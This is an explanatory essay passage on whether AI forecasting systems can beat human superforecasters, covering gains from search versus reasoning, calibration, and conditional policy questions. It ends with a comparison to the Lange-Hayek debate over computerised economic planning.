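The argument from irreducible error also depends on what evidence the forecaster has. The lowest achievable error is higher for a person who reads ten articles than for a machine that reads ten thousand. Even if superforecasters reason perfectly from what they have read, an AI could beat them by reading more. It is also unsafe to assume that today's best forecasters have reached the limit. A 2015 study described in the Hindustan Times found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted them 60 days ahead. Before anyone had identified the superforecasters, ordinary performance could have looked like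 the limit.

### Gains from search and gains from reasoning

Researchers can learn where AI's improvement comes from by changing what a system may read while keeping the model the same. *WorldReasoner* (2026) did this with questions about past events, letting the models search only articles published before the forecast date.

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 58.7% |
| Model alone, with an added step that simulates causes and effects | 56.6% |
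| Model with search | 68.8% |
| Model with search, shortly before the outcome | 74.7% |

The extra reasoning step didn't help, but search added ten points and later articles added six more. *AI forecasting in 2026* likewise reports that the Brier score of a system called AIA Forecaster was 3.6 times worse without search.

But a system has to reason to search well. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) lets each AI agent choose its next query after reading the earlier results. This worked far better than searching once, but search didn't bring the system up to the level of superforecasters. The system also has a supervising model that compares the agents' forecasts, and a final step that adjusts the probabilities.

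That final step, known as Platt scaling, can improve a forecast without any new facts about the event. Suppose events that a bot rated 70 percent likely have happened 80 percent of the time. A formula fitted to the bot's record can move its next 70 percent forecast closer to 80 percent. In the Metaculus review, this kind of correction improved bots' Brier scores by an average of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. For comparison, the gap between the best model and superforecasters in October 2025 was 0.020.

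*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) varied how much a model reasoned on 90 questions from a prediction market. A system that only reasoned and searched did markedly worse at low effort. A second system, which broke each question into factors before looking for evidence on them, stayed fairly stable. At medium and high effort, the second system was also more accurate with far fewer searches, so its advantage came from working out what to look for. The first system's improvement is harder to attribute to reasoning alone, because it could also search more as it reasoned more.

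A forecaster who works with an AI company gives a similar account in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). For one question, the company's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government files, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. These sources were public, so somebody had already recorded the missing facts. The forecaster thinks AI's main advantage is doing a week of research in half an hour, and that people often rely on judgment only because the full analysis would take them too long.

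Skill at predicting events may not carry over to choosing policies. An overseer wants to compare how many people will get vaccinated if the city sends the texts with how many will if it doesn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such "if" questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. A newer test was still in preparation. Even an accurate answer can mislead her, because cities that send reminders may differ from cities that don't. Causal diagrams are meant to expose this problem. The studies that Vivalt used largely avoid it, since almost all of them assigned people at random, but they cover only policies that somebody could test in a trial.

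### Could a computer plan an economy?

Economists had a similar argument about central planning of whole economies in the 1930s and 1940s. One objection was that planners would have to solve hundreds of thousands of equations to decide what every factory should produce. Oskar Lange, a Polish economist who favored socialism, replied that planners could find the right prices by trial and error, raising the price of anything that ran short and lowering the price of anything left unsold. In an essay published in 1967, he added that a computer could now solve the equations in less than a second.

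Friedrich Hayek, the best-known critic of planning, had shifted the argument in 1945 by holding that the main difficulty was getting the facts that belong in the equations. Those facts are scattered among millions of people, each of whom knows something about a particular machine, supplier or customer, and much of this knowledge never reaches a central office. If Hayek was right, the planner's question is limited by information, and a faster computer would not correct the equations.

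Suppose a shortage forces two canneries to use 20 fewer tons of tin between them. The first can switch to glass jars at a cost of $400 for each ton of tin it saves, and the second at a cost of $900. A planner who doesn't know these figures might cut each by 10 tons, which costs $13,000 in total. Cutting all 20 tons from the first would cost $8,000. Anyone with the two figures could work this out in seconds.

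Lange's trial and error partly avoids the problem, but only because the planner observes as well as calculates. A planner who changes a price and watches what sells and what runs short is running an experiment. Companies also now record much of what managers once kept in their heads, so a modern planner could read many facts that Hayek thought would stay local. Other facts don't exist until someone faces a decision. For example, a cannery may not find out what glass jars would cost until the price of tin rises enough for it to consider switching.

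The planner could ask the canneries for their figures, but both would have a reason to say $900 so they could keep their tin. If tin costs $600 a ton, the first cannery saves money by switching to glass and the second by staying with tin, so the planner doesn't have to rely on what either one reports.
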